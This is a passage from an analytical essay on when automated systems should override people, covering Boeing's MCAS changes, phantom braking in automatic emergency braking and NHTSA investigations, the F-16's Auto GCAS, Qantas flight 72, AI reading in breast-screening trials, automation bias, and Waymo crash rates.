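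Boeing described its changes to MCAS when the Indonesian report came out. Each one addresses a fault that had contributed to the crashes:

| Fault | Change |
| --- | --- |
| One bad sensor could activate MCAS | Both sensors must agree |
| MCAS started again after each correction | It activates only once in response to a bad reading |
| Repeated commands could overpower the pilot | A maximum limit, which the pilot can always override with the control column |
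| Pilots didn't know about MCAS or how to respond to it | New manuals and training |

Boeing claimed that the software changes would prevent the conditions in the Lion Air crash "from ever happening again". The changes did not make the hand wheel easier to turn at high speed, but pilots should rarely need the wheel if the system activates only once.

Requiring both sensors to agree makes MCAS less available, because the failure of either one now disables it. Suppose, for illustration, that each sensor has a one in 100,000 chance of reading dangerously high on a flight. With a single sensor, there would be 10 false activations per million flights. If the sensors fail independently, both would read high on only one flight in 10 billion, but MCAS would be unavailable on about 20 flights per million. This is an excellent trade for MCAS, because losing it makes the aircraft handle worse in a situation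 that pilots rarely get into, while a false activation can kill everyone on board.

Requiring a car's radar and camera to agree before automatic emergency braking (AEB) acts is less attractive than requiring sensors to agree before MCAS acts, because drivers need AEB far more often than airline pilots need MCAS.

### Where phantom braking comes from

AEB brakes needlessly when its software mistakes something harmless for an obstacle in the car's path. Many automotive radars are poor at measuring height. A road sign 100 metres away and five metres above the radar is less than three degrees above straight ahead, and the car approaches it at the same speed as it would a stopped lorry. A radar tilted upwards by one degree points 1.7 metres too high at that distance. Engineers can reduce these errors by having the software ignore stationary objects, but then it will also ignore stopped vehicles.

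Bends cause a similar problem, because the guardrail is directly in front of the car until the driver turns. Cameras can tell a bridge from a lorry more easily than radars can, but they can mistake a dark shadow for an object. American truckers have reported false braking for guardrails on curves and for the shadows of overpasses (*NHTSA*, in Land Line, a magazine published by the truckers' association OOIDA). Radars can also interfere with one another. In its current investigation of Freightliner trucks, NHTSA has asked the manufacturer about misaligned sensors, interference from other vehicles' radars and how the software handles false targets (NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA25006-01* (2026)).

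### NHTSA's investigations

NHTSA has investigated unexpected braking by several manufacturers' vehicles. The crashes and injuries in this table are allegations, gathered from owners and manufacturers:

| Vehicles | Complaints made to NHTSA | Alleged crashes | Alleged injury incidents | Latest known stage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tesla Model 3 and Y, 2021–22 | 1,182 | 0 | 0 | Closed June 2026 |
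| Honda CR-V 2017–22, Accord 2018–22 | 1,294 | 47 | 93 | Upgraded April 2024 |
| Honda Insight 2019–22, Passport 2019–23 | 106 | 3 | 2 or 3 | Upgraded January 2025 |
| Freightliner Cascadia, Western Star 5700, 2017–22 | 32 | 24 | 13 | Upgraded October 2025 |

NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026) describes the best-known case, in which Teslas slowed unexpectedly while adaptive cruise control, Autopilot or Full Self-Driving was on. The case concerned these features rather than AEB, so the software was the primary and the driver was the backup. Including complaints made to Tesla, the reports covered about 25,900 of the 695,000 cars. Cars typically lost 10 to 20 mph over one to three seconds at highway speed, often in sunshine with shadows on the road. Drivers typically pressed the accelerator to override the braking, and NHTSA identified no collisions.

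Some of the data were consistent with Tesla's switch from radar and cameras to cameras alone in mid-2021. Tesla updated its software in early 2022, and reports fell to 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and 3 in the first half of 2026. NHTSA closed the case because the demonstrated hazard was low, but noted that closing it was not a finding that no defect existed.

These drivers seem to have been much better backups than the ones in Volvo's test-track experiment, 28% of whom hit an object that the car had failed to brake for. One likely reason is that a driver can feel unexpected braking immediately, but has to notice the danger herself when the software fails to brake. So a human supervisor may be good at correcting needless actions and still be bad at noticing missing ones. The comparison is rough, however, since the Tesla complaints come from real roads, where there was often nothing nearby to hit.

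The Honda investigations concern AEB, which the company calls its Collision Mitigation Braking System. NHTSA upgraded the CR-V and Accord case to an engineering analysis, the stage that can lead to a recall (*Inadvertent Automatic Emergency Braking*, 2024). It later upgraded the Insight and Passport case too (*Inadvertent Automatic Emergency Braking*, 2025). In both cases, Honda suggested that some customers might not have understood the system's limitations. But many owners said that dealers couldn't reproduce the braking or had told them it was normal. Both investigations appear to be still open.

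Honda owners also sued. Honda argued at trial that the system was imperfect but not defective and that the owner's manuals explained its limits, according to Carscoops' *CR-V And Accord Owners Lose Eight-Year Phantom Braking Case Against Honda*. Daily Journal's *Jury delivers partial verdict for Honda in braking defect class action* (2026) reports that the jury rejected the contract claims but deadlocked on a claim under California consumer law, so Honda's win was less complete than Carscoops reported.

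Four months later, the company issued a free software update for the 2018–20 Accord and most 2017–19 CR-Vs. American Honda's *Product Update* (2026), the first notice to dealers, attributed possible "unexpected vehicle deceleration" to "software programming issues". A week later, the company replaced it with a version that described the update as changing when and how strongly the car slows down "to enhance driver experience". The second version also covers adaptive cruise control and a system that helps keep the car on the road. Neither notice establishes that the software caused any particular crash, but an owner who read only the second would not learn that Honda had found a problem.

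The Freightliner case has the fewest reports but some of the most serious. NHTSA's *Automatic Emergency Braking Errors* (2025) covers an estimated 250,000 trucks and 347 reports, one of which involved a death. The manufacturer, Daimler Truck, said the vast majority of false activations were very brief and slowed the truck by 5 mph, but Land Line reports that some trucks stopped completely in a traffic lane.

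Suppose a driver follows a truck at 65 mph (29 metres a second) and brakes the same way the truck does, but a second and a half later. If the truck slows by 5 mph, the gap between them shrinks by about 3 metres. If the truck stops completely, the gap shrinks by 44 metres, which is more than the 29 metres available to someone following one second behind. A designer can therefore make false activations much less dangerous by limiting how long they last, even if they happen just as often.

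Daimler Truck offered four braking systems on these trucks. NHTSA found that the three Detroit Assurance versions failed at similar rates, while the fourth system, Wabco OnGuard, had a significantly lower rate of claims on the same models. If owners of both brands were equally likely to report a problem, the technology of the time could have prevented many of the false activations. OnGuard wasn't necessarily safer overall, because a system that brakes less often may also miss more real dangers.

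None of these investigations gives a rate per mile, and people are more likely to report braking that led to a crash. The investigations also don't cast much doubt on the overall benefit of AEB in cars. In the mileage data, cars with AEB were hit from behind slightly less often than cars without it, though there is no similar finding for these trucks.

### False-activation tests and truckers' objections

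The US standard for AEB in cars and other light vehicles includes two false-activation tests, both at 80 km/h. In one, the car drives over a steel plate like those that cover holes at roadworks, and in the other it drives between two parked cars. The car fails if AEB slows it by more than about a quarter of *g* (2.5 m/s²).

These tests cover two well-known kinds of false target but not overpasses, shadows, guardrails or interference. They also can't measure how often AEB brakes for no reason on ordinary roads. A car that did so once every 5,000 miles, or two or three times a year for its owner, could easily pass both tests. NHTSA called them only a baseline when it proposed them in 2023.

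The requirements for real dangers are much stricter. According to NHTSA (2024), a car must avoid any contact with the test vehicle or dummy pedestrian. Manufacturers asked to be allowed a few failures, such as by passing five runs out of seven, but the agency refused. A manufacturer unsure where to set its software's threshold therefore has a stronger legal reason to make the car brake too readily than too reluctantly. It still has commercial reasons not to annoy customers with needless braking, and NHTSA can order a recall, but both work only after the cars have been sold.

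The standard also bans controls whose only purpose is to turn AEB off, but it allows the system to deactivate itself in certain situations. The car must alert the driver when a fault or blocked sensor leaves AEB below the required performance.

American regulators have been considering a separate mandate for heavy trucks, and many truckers oppose it. OOIDA's executive vice president, Lewie Pugh, told a House committee in 2024 that technology that works well on cars might not on trucks, according to Land Line. He pointed out that trucks vary in weight and that a tanker full of moving liquid has to stop differently from a trailer full of paper towels.

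Physics supports part of Pugh's argument. At 65 mph, a car that can brake at 9 m/s² has to start braking at least 1.6 seconds before it would otherwise hit a stationary obstacle. A loaded truck that can brake at only 5 m/s² has to start 2.9 seconds before, when far more of the apparent dangers will turn out to be harmless. But a truck can also do far more damage if it hits a queue of cars, so a justified intervention can prevent more harm. His argument is a good reason to test truck systems separately, with different loads, and to limit false activations, but a weaker reason to have no requirement at all.

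### The F-16's automatic recovery and Qantas flight 72

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which the US Air Force began installing on its F-16s in 2014, is a machine override with a much better record than MCAS. Pilots sometimes fly into the ground because they are disoriented, are concentrating on a target, or have passed out in a hard turn that drained the blood from their heads.

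Auto GCAS continuously predicts the path the jet would follow if it rolled upright and pulled up hard, and compares it with a stored map of the terrain. It takes over only when the pilot has almost run out of time to avoid the ground. Its developers ranked their requirements in strict order: do no harm, do not impede the pilot, and avoid collisions. Preventing crashes came last because pilots who found the system dangerous or annoying would have turned it off.

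By the early 2020s, the Air Force and the manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, credited Auto GCAS with saving at least ten pilots. In 2016, a trainee passed out over Arizona and his jet went into a dive. The system pulled it up while his instructor shouted at him over the radio to recover. The Air Force and Lockheed Martin have an interest in the system's success, but the unconscious pilot would almost certainly have died without it. Researchers studying AEB rarely have such clear evidence about a single case.

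Designing Auto GCAS was easier than designing AEB in one important respect: another car may get out of the way, but a mountain won't.

On 7 October 2008, Qantas flight 72, an Airbus A330, was cruising from Singapore to Perth when one of its three air-data units began sending brief false readings, including very high angles of attack. Airbus aircraft have envelope protection, meaning the flight computers refuse or correct commands that would take the aircraft outside safe limits. The computers twice pushed the nose down sharply, and people not wearing seat belts hit the ceiling. At least 110 passengers and nine crew were injured, some seriously, but nobody died.

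Unlike MCAS, the A330 compared data from three sources. When one reading suddenly differed from the others, the computers kept using the last good value for 1.2 seconds. Investigators found that a second false spike could get through if it arrived just as the 1.2 seconds ended. Extra sensors were not enough without a sound way to combine their data. The captain pulled back on his control stick as soon as the nose dropped and at first got no response, but the false command lasted less than two seconds and he then recovered. MCAS, by contrast, repeated its false command for several minutes.

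### When a machine should be able to override a person

Let *p* be the probability that a danger is real when the machine is about to act. If it is real, acting prevents harm *B*. If it isn't, acting causes harm *C*. The machine should act only if *pB* is greater than (1 − *p*)*C*, which means that

*p* > *C* / (*B* + *C*)

If a needless intervention does a hundredth of the harm that a justified one prevents, it is worth intervening at a 1% chance of danger. If a needless intervention does ten times the harm that a justified one prevents, the chance has to be above 91%. The original MCAS was closer to the second case because it prevented awkward handling at the risk of losing the aircraft. Yet it acted on readings from only one sensor.

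This is the case for limiting override authority. A short or gentle intervention has a smaller *C*, so the machine can use it earlier, while the evidence is still weak. The early Mercedes system followed this logic by braking in stages. The limit has to cover the total effect, including repeated interventions. But a tighter limit makes *B* smaller, because a car that is only allowed to brake gently will hit things it could have avoided by braking hard.

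Independent sensing raises *p*, as long as the sensors don't fail for the same reason. Waiting also raises *p*, as the base-rate calculation for AEB showed. Auto GCAS can wait until *p* is close to 1 and still prevent the crash entirely, which AEB often can't do at high speed.

A clear way to cancel an intervention reduces the harm from false activations, but people can also use it to stop justified ones. In the earlier example, AEB brakes for three real dangers and two harmless situations per million miles. Suppose drivers would cancel 90% of the needless interventions but also, in a panic, 10% of the justified ones. If each justified intervention prevents 10 units of harm and each needless one causes 1, cancelling avoids 1.8 units of harm and allows 3, so drivers would be safer without the option to cancel. If each needless intervention causes 5 units, cancelling avoids 9 and still allows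 3, so the option makes drivers safer.

Whether overrides should be easy to cancel depends on how well people can tell correct interventions from mistaken ones. The drivers in the Tesla investigation could usually see that the road was clear, and pressing the accelerator was a quick and natural response. But the same response would be disastrous for a driver who had mistaken the accelerator for the brake. NHTSA has asked Daimler Truck whether drivers must fully release the accelerator before they can override AEB by pressing it. Such a rule would give some protection against that mistake, but it would also delay a driver who is right to override.

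People should be able to cancel an automatic action without losing the controls they need to do the job. The 737's cut-off switches stopped MCAS but also disabled the pilots' electric trim, so the Ethiopian crew had to either leave MCAS on and counter it or trim the aircraft by hand with a wheel they couldn't move. Pilots can cancel Auto GCAS with a switch on the control stick and keep flying normally.

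People can use a way to cancel only if they know it exists and recognise when they need it. Boeing failed to give the Lion Air pilots that knowledge. The Ethiopian Airlines crew knew much more and still crashed, so disclosure can't make up for a machine with too much authority. Disclosure may also make people rely more on the backup, although Cabrall's short experiment found no sign of this. Drivers of cars with AEB need to know less than the pilots did, because a single false activation is usually over before they could remember any instructions.

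## Breast-screening trials with AI as second reader and as first reader

Nobody seems to have run a large trial on public roads that compares people backing up software with software backing up people. Breast screening comes closer, because radiologists and software have read the same X-rays in several different orders, in studies that together cover more than 600,000 women. Biopsies show which suspicious findings were cancer.

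### Double reading and four ways to add AI

In most organised European programmes, two radiologists read each woman's mammogram, a set of X-ray images of the breasts. According to *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI in screen-reading*, if either finds it suspicious, the case usually goes to a further discussion to decide whether to recall her for more tests.

Like the reactor protection system with two channels, double reading reduces misses but produces more false alarms, many of which the discussion then removes. It still leaves many cancers undetected. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* cites detection rates of only 70% to 72% in the German programme between 2011 and 2016. Some of the undetected cancers will have been too small to see or have grown after the screening.

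Double reading also takes up a lot of scarce staff time. The UK has 30% fewer radiologists than it needs, according to *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*. Most of the trials therefore test whether AI can replace some human reading, and only a few test what it adds as an extra check. Researchers have tried four main arrangements:

| Arrangement | What the software does | What radiologists do |
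| --- | --- | --- |
| Independent reader | Reads every mammogram | One reads every mammogram without seeing the software's result |
| Alert afterwards | Gives an alert if a radiologist has called a very suspicious mammogram normal | Read first, then accept or reject the alert |
| Sorting | Scores every mammogram before anyone reads it | One reads the low-scoring mammograms and two read the high-scoring ones |
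| Reading alone | Clears some or all mammograms as normal with no human check | Look only at the rest |

The alert is the closest to a machine-backup design such as AEB.

### AI as an independent reader

Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence for breast cancer detection in screening mammography in Sweden*, tested the first arrangement at a Stockholm hospital. In their study, ScreenTrustCAD, two radiologists and an AI system each read the mammograms of 55,581 women without seeing one another's results. If any of the three flagged a woman's mammogram, two radiologists discussed it, this time with the AI's findings in front of them. Because every woman had all three readings, the researchers could work out what each combination of readers would have found:

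| Readers | Women flagged | Women recalled | Cancers found |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two radiologists | 4,104 | 1,629 | 250 |
| One radiologist and AI | 4,972 | 1,556 | 261 |
| AI alone | 3,162 | 861 | 246 |
| Two radiologists and AI | 6,002 | 1,716 | 269 |

With AI in place of one of the two radiologists, screening found 4% more cancers with 4% fewer recalls, and the radiologists' initial reading was halved. Whether we call the AI the first or second reader makes no difference here, because order can affect a reading only if one reader sees the other's result.

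These counts also allow a rough test of whether radiologists and AI miss the same cancers. The AI found 19 that both radiologists missed, the radiologists found 23 that the AI missed, and both sides flagged 227. If their failures were independent, only about two more cancers would have got past all three readers (19 × 23 ÷ 227), so the radiologists would have missed about 21. But if Stockholm's radiologists did about as well as Germany's, they missed around 100. The AI and the radiologists therefore seem to have missed the same cancers far more often than they would if their failures were independent, as the correlated-error model predicts. In the extreme case, a cancer is too small for anyone to see, so all three readers miss it.

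The radiologists in the discussion were much less likely to recall a woman flagged only by the AI than one flagged by a colleague. The AI alone flagged 1,898 women, and the radiologists recalled 87 of them, or 5% (both counts come from subtracting one row of the table from another). They recalled 40% of the women whom at least one radiologist had flagged. Yet 22% of the 87 turned out to have cancer, compared with 15% of the recalled women whom a radiologist had flagged. *Human-AI Interaction in the ScreenTrustCAD Trial*, by Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues, reports the same pattern.

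Dembrower's group suggest that knowing two colleagues had seen nothing made the radiologists more likely to dismiss the AI's finding. If so, they probably dismissed some real cancers, much as a panicking driver might cancel AEB when it was right to brake. The AI-alone row would also understate recalls, because without two normal readings to reassure them, the radiologists in the discussion would probably have recalled more of the women the AI had flagged.

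Other studies have used stored mammograms to simulate replacing one radiologist, with mixed results. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* estimated that Google's system would raise detection by 17.7% and cut reading time by 32% in the British health service. *Artificial intelligence (AI) for breast cancer screening*, a study of the BreastScreen programme, found a small fall in detection. In *Multi-vendor evaluation of artificial intelligence as an independent reader for double reading*, the share of cases that needed a further human decision rose from 3.3% to 12.3%, though total human workload fell by at least 30%.

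These differences probably reflect the software and its settings as much as the arrangement. Google's system needed its threshold reset when it ran at 12 British sites, because the new data differed so much from the old. A much larger test, now under way, will enrol 700,000 women at 30 British sites, according to *AI Replaces Second Mammogram Readers in UK Trial* (Yesil, 2026).

### An alert after the radiologist has decided

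*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports the best evidence on software backing up people. The study, PRAIM, followed 461,818 women at 12 German screening sites. For 260,739 of them, at least one of the two radiologists reading the mammogram used AI. The software showed radiologists a "normal" tag on some mammograms before they read them. A separate "safety net" alert appeared only after a radiologist had judged a mammogram normal and the software had rated it very suspicious.

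The safety net worked like this:

| Step | Women |
| --- | --- |
| Software rated the mammogram very suspicious | 3,959 |
| Radiologist had called it normal, so the alert appeared | 2,233 |
| Radiologist accepted the alert | 1,077 |
| Recalled for tests | 541 |
| Diagnosed with cancer | 204 |

An alert appeared for about one woman in 117, and one alert in 11 led to a cancer diagnosis. A needless alert only requires a second look, and the median reading time for these examinations was 99 seconds. A system that braked by itself would be terrible if only one in 11 of its interventions was needed.

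Eisemann and colleagues say that the 204 cancers would otherwise have been missed. That is probably too strong, since a second radiologist also read each mammogram and might have found some of the cancers anyway. But radiologists also rejected 1,156 alerts, and until the follow-up is complete, nobody knows how many of the women whose alerts were rejected had cancer. Even if the alert was responsible for only half of the 204 diagnoses, it added substantially to the number of cancers that double reading alone would have found.

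The software tagged 59% of the mammograms in the AI group as "normal", and radiologists read these in a median of 16 seconds, compared with 30 seconds for those with neither a tag nor an alert. Reading easy cases faster is sensible, but radiologists who expect to find nothing may overlook a cancer in a mammogram that the software wrongly tagged as normal.

The published counts are slight evidence that the software's "normal" tag may have led radiologists to miss cancers. In the control group, where neither radiologist used the AI viewer, radiologists found 25 cancers among the 107,164 mammograms that the software rated normal. At that rate, radiologists in the AI group should have found about 36 among their 154,891, but they found 20. The gap could be due to chance, or to radiologists switching to their old viewer when a mammogram worried them. If the tag did cause the gap, it led radiologists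 to miss about 16 cancers, far fewer than the alert seems to have helped them find.

The researchers estimated that both features together raised cancer detection by 17.6% (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%) and left recalls about the same. That estimate depends heavily on a statistical correction, without which detection was only 8% higher with AI. The correction was needed because PRAIM wasn't randomised. Radiologists chose for each mammogram whether to use the AI viewer, and some used it for those tagged normal, then switched to their old software for the rest. Super Cruise drivers similarly gave the software more of the easy driving.

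The researchers tested the correction in several ways, including a placebo analysis that should have found no effect and found almost none. But some of them work for Vara, which makes the software, and a randomised trial would be more convincing. The lack of randomisation matters less for the safety-net counts, which come from following individual alerts through to diagnosis.

*Prospective implementation of AI-assisted screen reading to improve early detection of breast cancer* gives some independent support. In that study, AI was an additional reader after two radiologists had finished. This required 4% to 6% more reading and found extra cancers, 83% of them invasive, with few or no unnecessary recalls.

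### Software that sorts the mammograms first

*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) describes MASAI, the largest randomised trial, which assigned almost 106,000 Swedish women to standard double reading or to a procedure that began with AI.

The AI gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read each mammogram that scored 9 or lower, and two read each of the 7% that scored 10. The radiologists could see the score from the start. For scores of 8 or more, the software also marked suspicious areas, but it hid the marks at first, and the radiologists were instructed to turn them on only at the end of their reading.

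The trial's main outcome was interval cancers, meaning those diagnosed after a clear screening result and before the next screening, or within two years. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double*, published that result. The last row of the table converts their rates into numbers of women:

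| | With AI | Standard double reading |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Women screened | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Recalled women without cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |

The AI procedure found 29% more cancers with 44% fewer readings and almost no extra false alarms. The researchers aimed to show that the rate of interval cancers was no more than 20% higher with AI. The ratio was 0.88, with a confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18, so the procedure narrowly met the limit of 1.20. The Straits Times' *AI screening helps catch aggressive breast cancers earlier, Swedish trial finds* reported a drop of about 12%, but a difference of 11 cancers could easily be chance.

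The procedure found 76 more cancers at screening but prevented only about 11 interval cancers, so most of the additional cancers would not have been detected before the next screening. Some would have been found then, at a later stage, and finding them earlier is a benefit. Others might never have caused harm. Hernström and colleagues point out that AI found no more of the lowest-grade early cancers, which are the most likely to be harmless, but only longer follow-up can show how much the women benefited.

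The same doubt applies to the improvement in sensitivity from 73.8% to 80.5%. Gommers and colleagues' figures match the number of cancers found at screening divided by the total number of screen-detected and interval cancers. Finding a harmless cancer raises that percentage as much as finding a deadly one.

In MASAI the software read each mammogram first, and for more than nine women in ten its score meant that one fewer person read the mammogram. The radiologist then read it knowing the score. Hernström and colleagues wanted the score to create what they call a "beneficial bias", which should make radiologists less inclined to raise false alarms over low-risk mammograms and more careful with high-risk ones. Only the hidden marks resemble a machine backup, and the trial can't separate their effect from that of the scores. MASAI is therefore not proof that people should do the work and machines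 should back them up.

MASAI doesn't support the human-backup design used in partially automated cars either. A radiologist still read every mammogram instead of watching software do it. Radiologists also used their own judgement, recalling only 39% of the women in the top 1% of risk even though they were told to recall these women unless the finding was obviously false.

Hernström and colleagues suggest that the radiologists got better at working with the AI, and perhaps came to trust it more, as the trial went on. *Augmentation or erosion?* gives interim detection rates for the first 80,000 women of 6.1 cancers per 1,000 with AI and 5.1 without. Combined with the final figures, these imply rates of roughly 7.2 with AI and 4.5 without for the last 26,000 women. The fall in the control group can't be due to practice with AI, so at least part of the widening gap is probably chance.

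We can't tell which order is best by comparing the trials. AI raised cancer detection by 29% in MASAI, about 18% in PRAIM and 4% in ScreenTrustCAD, but the three used different software and thresholds and ran in different national programmes. To learn whether order matters, researchers would have to randomly assign the same radiologists to see the same software's output before or after they read the mammograms.

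### AI reading alone

A Spanish trial published in March 2026 went further than MASAI by letting AI, under one procedure, clear mammograms without a radiologist reading them. According to cancer.fr, 31,301 women had their mammograms assessed between March 2022 and January 2024 by standard double reading and, in parallel, by the AI procedure, in which the software cleared low-risk cases and helped radiologists read the rest.

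Radiologists had to read only about a third of the examinations. Allegretto's *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* reports that the procedure found 15% more cancers but led to nearly 15% more women being recalled. The abstract by Elías-Cabot and her colleagues shows that both increases came from ordinary digital mammograms, with little change for newer three-dimensional ones.

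Secondary accounts differ on whether the trial met its criteria for being no worse than double reading. Diagnostic Imaging (2026) says that it did, while a summary attached to the abstract says that it did not. The trial may have met the criteria for detection but not for recalls, or the reverse.

Automatically clearing mammograms can't increase the number of cancers found, because it only takes away a radiologist's chance to find one. The increase in detected cancers must therefore have come from the mammograms that radiologists read with AI support. Automatic clearing saved work, but evaluating it also requires knowing how many cancers it missed.

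In PRAIM, Eisemann and colleagues calculated what would have happened if no radiologist had read the mammograms that the AI tagged normal. Radiologists would have had 57% less reading to do. Recalls would have been 15% lower than in the control group, and cancer detection 16.7% higher, but the 20 cancers that radiologists found in those mammograms would have been missed.

Radiologists backing up the AI read almost 155,000 women's mammograms and recalled 1,905 women to find those 20 cancers, or 95 women for each cancer. Across the whole AI group, they recalled about seven women for each cancer found. A programme short of radiologists might find more cancers by using their time elsewhere, though it would then miss cancers like these 20.

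In ScreenTrustCAD's AI-alone arrangement, radiologists still discussed every mammogram the AI flagged. This protected women against the AI's false alarms but not its missed cancers, because nobody would have looked at the mammograms it cleared. Drivers supervising software also seem better at correcting needless braking than at noticing when the software fails to brake.

Few researchers are ready to remove radiologists. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* concludes that AI is well supported as a second reader but not as an autonomous replacement. It puts the average accuracy of AI alone at 0.89, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, but predicts that a new study's result could fall anywhere from 0.73 to 0.96. A programme therefore can't assume that software that did well elsewhere will do well on its own mammograms. Gommers told reporters that MASAI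 didn't support replacing health professionals either.

### How wrong suggestions mislead readers

A radiologist who sees the AI's opinion before forming her own may adopt its mistakes. This is automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on an automated system. Dratsch and colleagues (2023) tested it by showing radiologists mammograms with suggested ratings, presented as an AI's, on the standard scale of suspicion. Some of the suggestions were wrong. *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology* reports that even the most experienced readers did significantly worse when the suggestion was wrong.

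Experience seems to give better protection in some tasks. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for bulging blood vessels in brain scans, with and without AI. On scans where the AI had marked a harmless feature, inexperienced readers correctly rated 19 of 30 as unremarkable without AI, but only 7 with it. Moderately experienced readers dropped from 18 to 14, and very experienced readers stayed at 19. Each group had only three readers, so we can't tell how far this would hold for other experts.

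False marks like these do limited harm in screening because a later discussion or further tests can correct them, but a missing mark is more dangerous. Alberdi and colleagues (2004) studied an older detection program, using a set of mammograms on which it had failed unusually often. When the program did not mark a cancer, readers using it were less likely to find that cancer than readers working without it. The readers using it seem to have taken the lack of a mark as a sign that the mammogram was normal.

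Machine backup has this problem too, because a silent backup can be reassuring. An alert that appears only after the radiologist has decided can't directly influence that decision. But she knows the safety net is there, and over months she might start to read less carefully. PRAIM's data come from the early stages of AI use, so they can't rule this out.

Not all changes of mind reflect automation bias. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence in* asked trainee radiologists why they changed their ratings after seeing AI output. They said the AI had pointed out something they had overlooked about as often as they said they trusted it more than themselves. But when they became more confident without changing the rating, the main reason was trust in the AI. In those cases, the AI may have reassured them without making them look again.

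### Why older detection software disappointed

Radiologists had software backing them up long before deep learning. American clinics widely adopted computer-aided detection (CAD) in the 2000s. It was intended as a second look, with the radiologist reading the images first and then viewing the software's marks. Some people also proposed using CAD in place of a second radiologist. Azavedo, Zackrisson and colleagues (2012) reviewed that question in *Is single reading with computer-aided detection (CAD) as good as double reading*.

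Computer-aided detection software performed poorly as a second reader. Fenton and colleagues (2007) found that clinics which adopted it recalled more women and did more biopsies without clearly finding more cancers. Lehman and colleagues (2015) found no improvement in accuracy, and radiologists who worked both with and without the software detected fewer cancers when they used it. The software was meant to back up the radiologist, so having the person read first doesn't guarantee a good result.

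One reason was that the old programs often marked harmless spots. They looked for patterns that engineers had specified, such as clusters of bright specks. If about six in 1,000 screened women have cancer, a program that marked something on half of the normal mammograms would produce more than 80 false marks for each cancer it caught, even if it caught them all. Radiologists would learn to dismiss the marks, including the correct ones.

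Newer software learns from examples instead. Vara's developers trained theirs on more than two million images, with biopsy results among the labels. Its safety net can be set to react to only the most suspicious 1.5% of mammograms, and it alerts the radiologist only if they have disagreed, which is how it achieves one cancer for every 11 alerts. The older studies are therefore weak evidence of how well today's software detects cancer, but the human reactions they recorded could easily recur if a program gave too many alerts or too much reassurance.

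### What carries over to driving

The clearest difference between driving and screening is how much time people have to respond. Volvo's test drivers had about three seconds to notice that their car wasn't going to brake, while a radiologist can look at an alert for as long as she likes. Screening software can therefore leave the decision to her, whereas automatic emergency braking often has to act before the driver could respond.

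Screening programmes can also keep two readings blind to each other. A driver supervising partial automation can't judge the steering independently, because she feels what the software is doing the whole time, and its smooth driving works like a constant "normal" tag. AEB is closer to PRAIM's safety net, because it shows the driver nothing until it detects danger, so she has to make her own judgement first. The screening evidence supports keeping that design. A dashboard light that meant "no hazard detected" could make drivers more likely to miss hazards, just as Alberdi's readers were more likely to miss cancers that the software hadn't marked.

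When two readers disagree, a discussion can settle it. In ScreenTrustCAD, replacing one radiologist with AI increased the number of flagged women by 21%, but recalls fell because other radiologists dismissed most of the false alarms. Nobody in a car can review an alarm in time, so the car brakes on any false alarm the software doesn't filter out.

Radiologists also get much more practice than drivers. Most of the radiologists in MASAI read over 5,000 mammograms a year, which at the trial's detection rates would include 25 or more cancers. In the earlier example, a supervising driver met one dangerous error in ten years. Radiologists' success with software that reads first is therefore weak evidence that drivers could safely supervise driving software.

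## Evidence on keeping the human in charge once the machine performs better

In parts of a few American cities, software may now drive better than people do, which would make it harder to argue that the person should drive and the software should back her up.

### Driverless taxis and human drivers in the same cities

Waymo's taxis carry passengers with nobody at the wheel. In an IIHS study, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, compared their crashes from 2021 to 2024 with those of human drivers in the same urban areas. Per mile, the taxis had 68% fewer crashes of the kind that people report to the police (95% confidence interval 60% to 75%):

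| Urban area | Waymo miles (millions) | Waymo crashes | Waymo crashes per million miles | Human crashes per million miles | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Phoenix | 28.2 | 31 | 1.10 | 4.63 | −76% |
| San Francisco | 16.0 | 25 | 1.56 | 2.40 | −35% |
| Los Angeles | 5.2 | 6 | 1.16 | 4.01 | −71% |
| Austin | 0.6 | 2 | 3.60 | 3.48 | +3% |
| All | 50.0 | 64 | 1.28 | 4.06 | −68% |

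The Austin result is almost useless because it rests on only two crashes. The true rate there could be anything from an eighth of the human rate to nearly four times the human rate. The mix of cities has little effect on the overall result. If people had driven Waymo's miles in each city at that city's human crash rate, they would have had about 192 crashes. Waymo had 64, which is still 67% fewer.

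A bigger worry is how the researchers decided which crashes to count. Waymo had to report even trivial contact, whereas drivers fail to report about half of all crashes. The researchers therefore read the companies' descriptions of 736 crashes and kept the 22% that they judged a reasonable person would have reported to the police. That judgement is subjective, but it would have to be badly wrong to change the conclusion. They counted 64 of Waymo's 372 driverless crashes, and it would take about 203 to match the human rate. They also counted 39 doubtful cases against Waymo.

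The study covers only city streets, so its result can't be applied to fast roads. Waymo's driverless cars did not use motorways at the time, and the researchers left motorways out of the human figures too. Nearly half of Waymo's crashes happened where the speed limit was 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of the human drivers' crashes. This difference doesn't necessarily bias the comparison in Waymo's favour, since Tesla's figures show more major collisions per mile on local streets than on faster roads.

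It also cannot be applied to other companies. Only Waymo published its driverless mileage, so nobody can calculate a comparable rate for Cruise, a rival that stopped driverless operation in 2023 after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian.

The study is also too small to compare deaths. Waymo had no fatal crashes, but at the human rate it would have had only about one in 50 million miles, with a one in three chance of none. Injury crashes were 81% less frequent, partly because about half of the Waymo cars that crashed had nobody inside to hurt.

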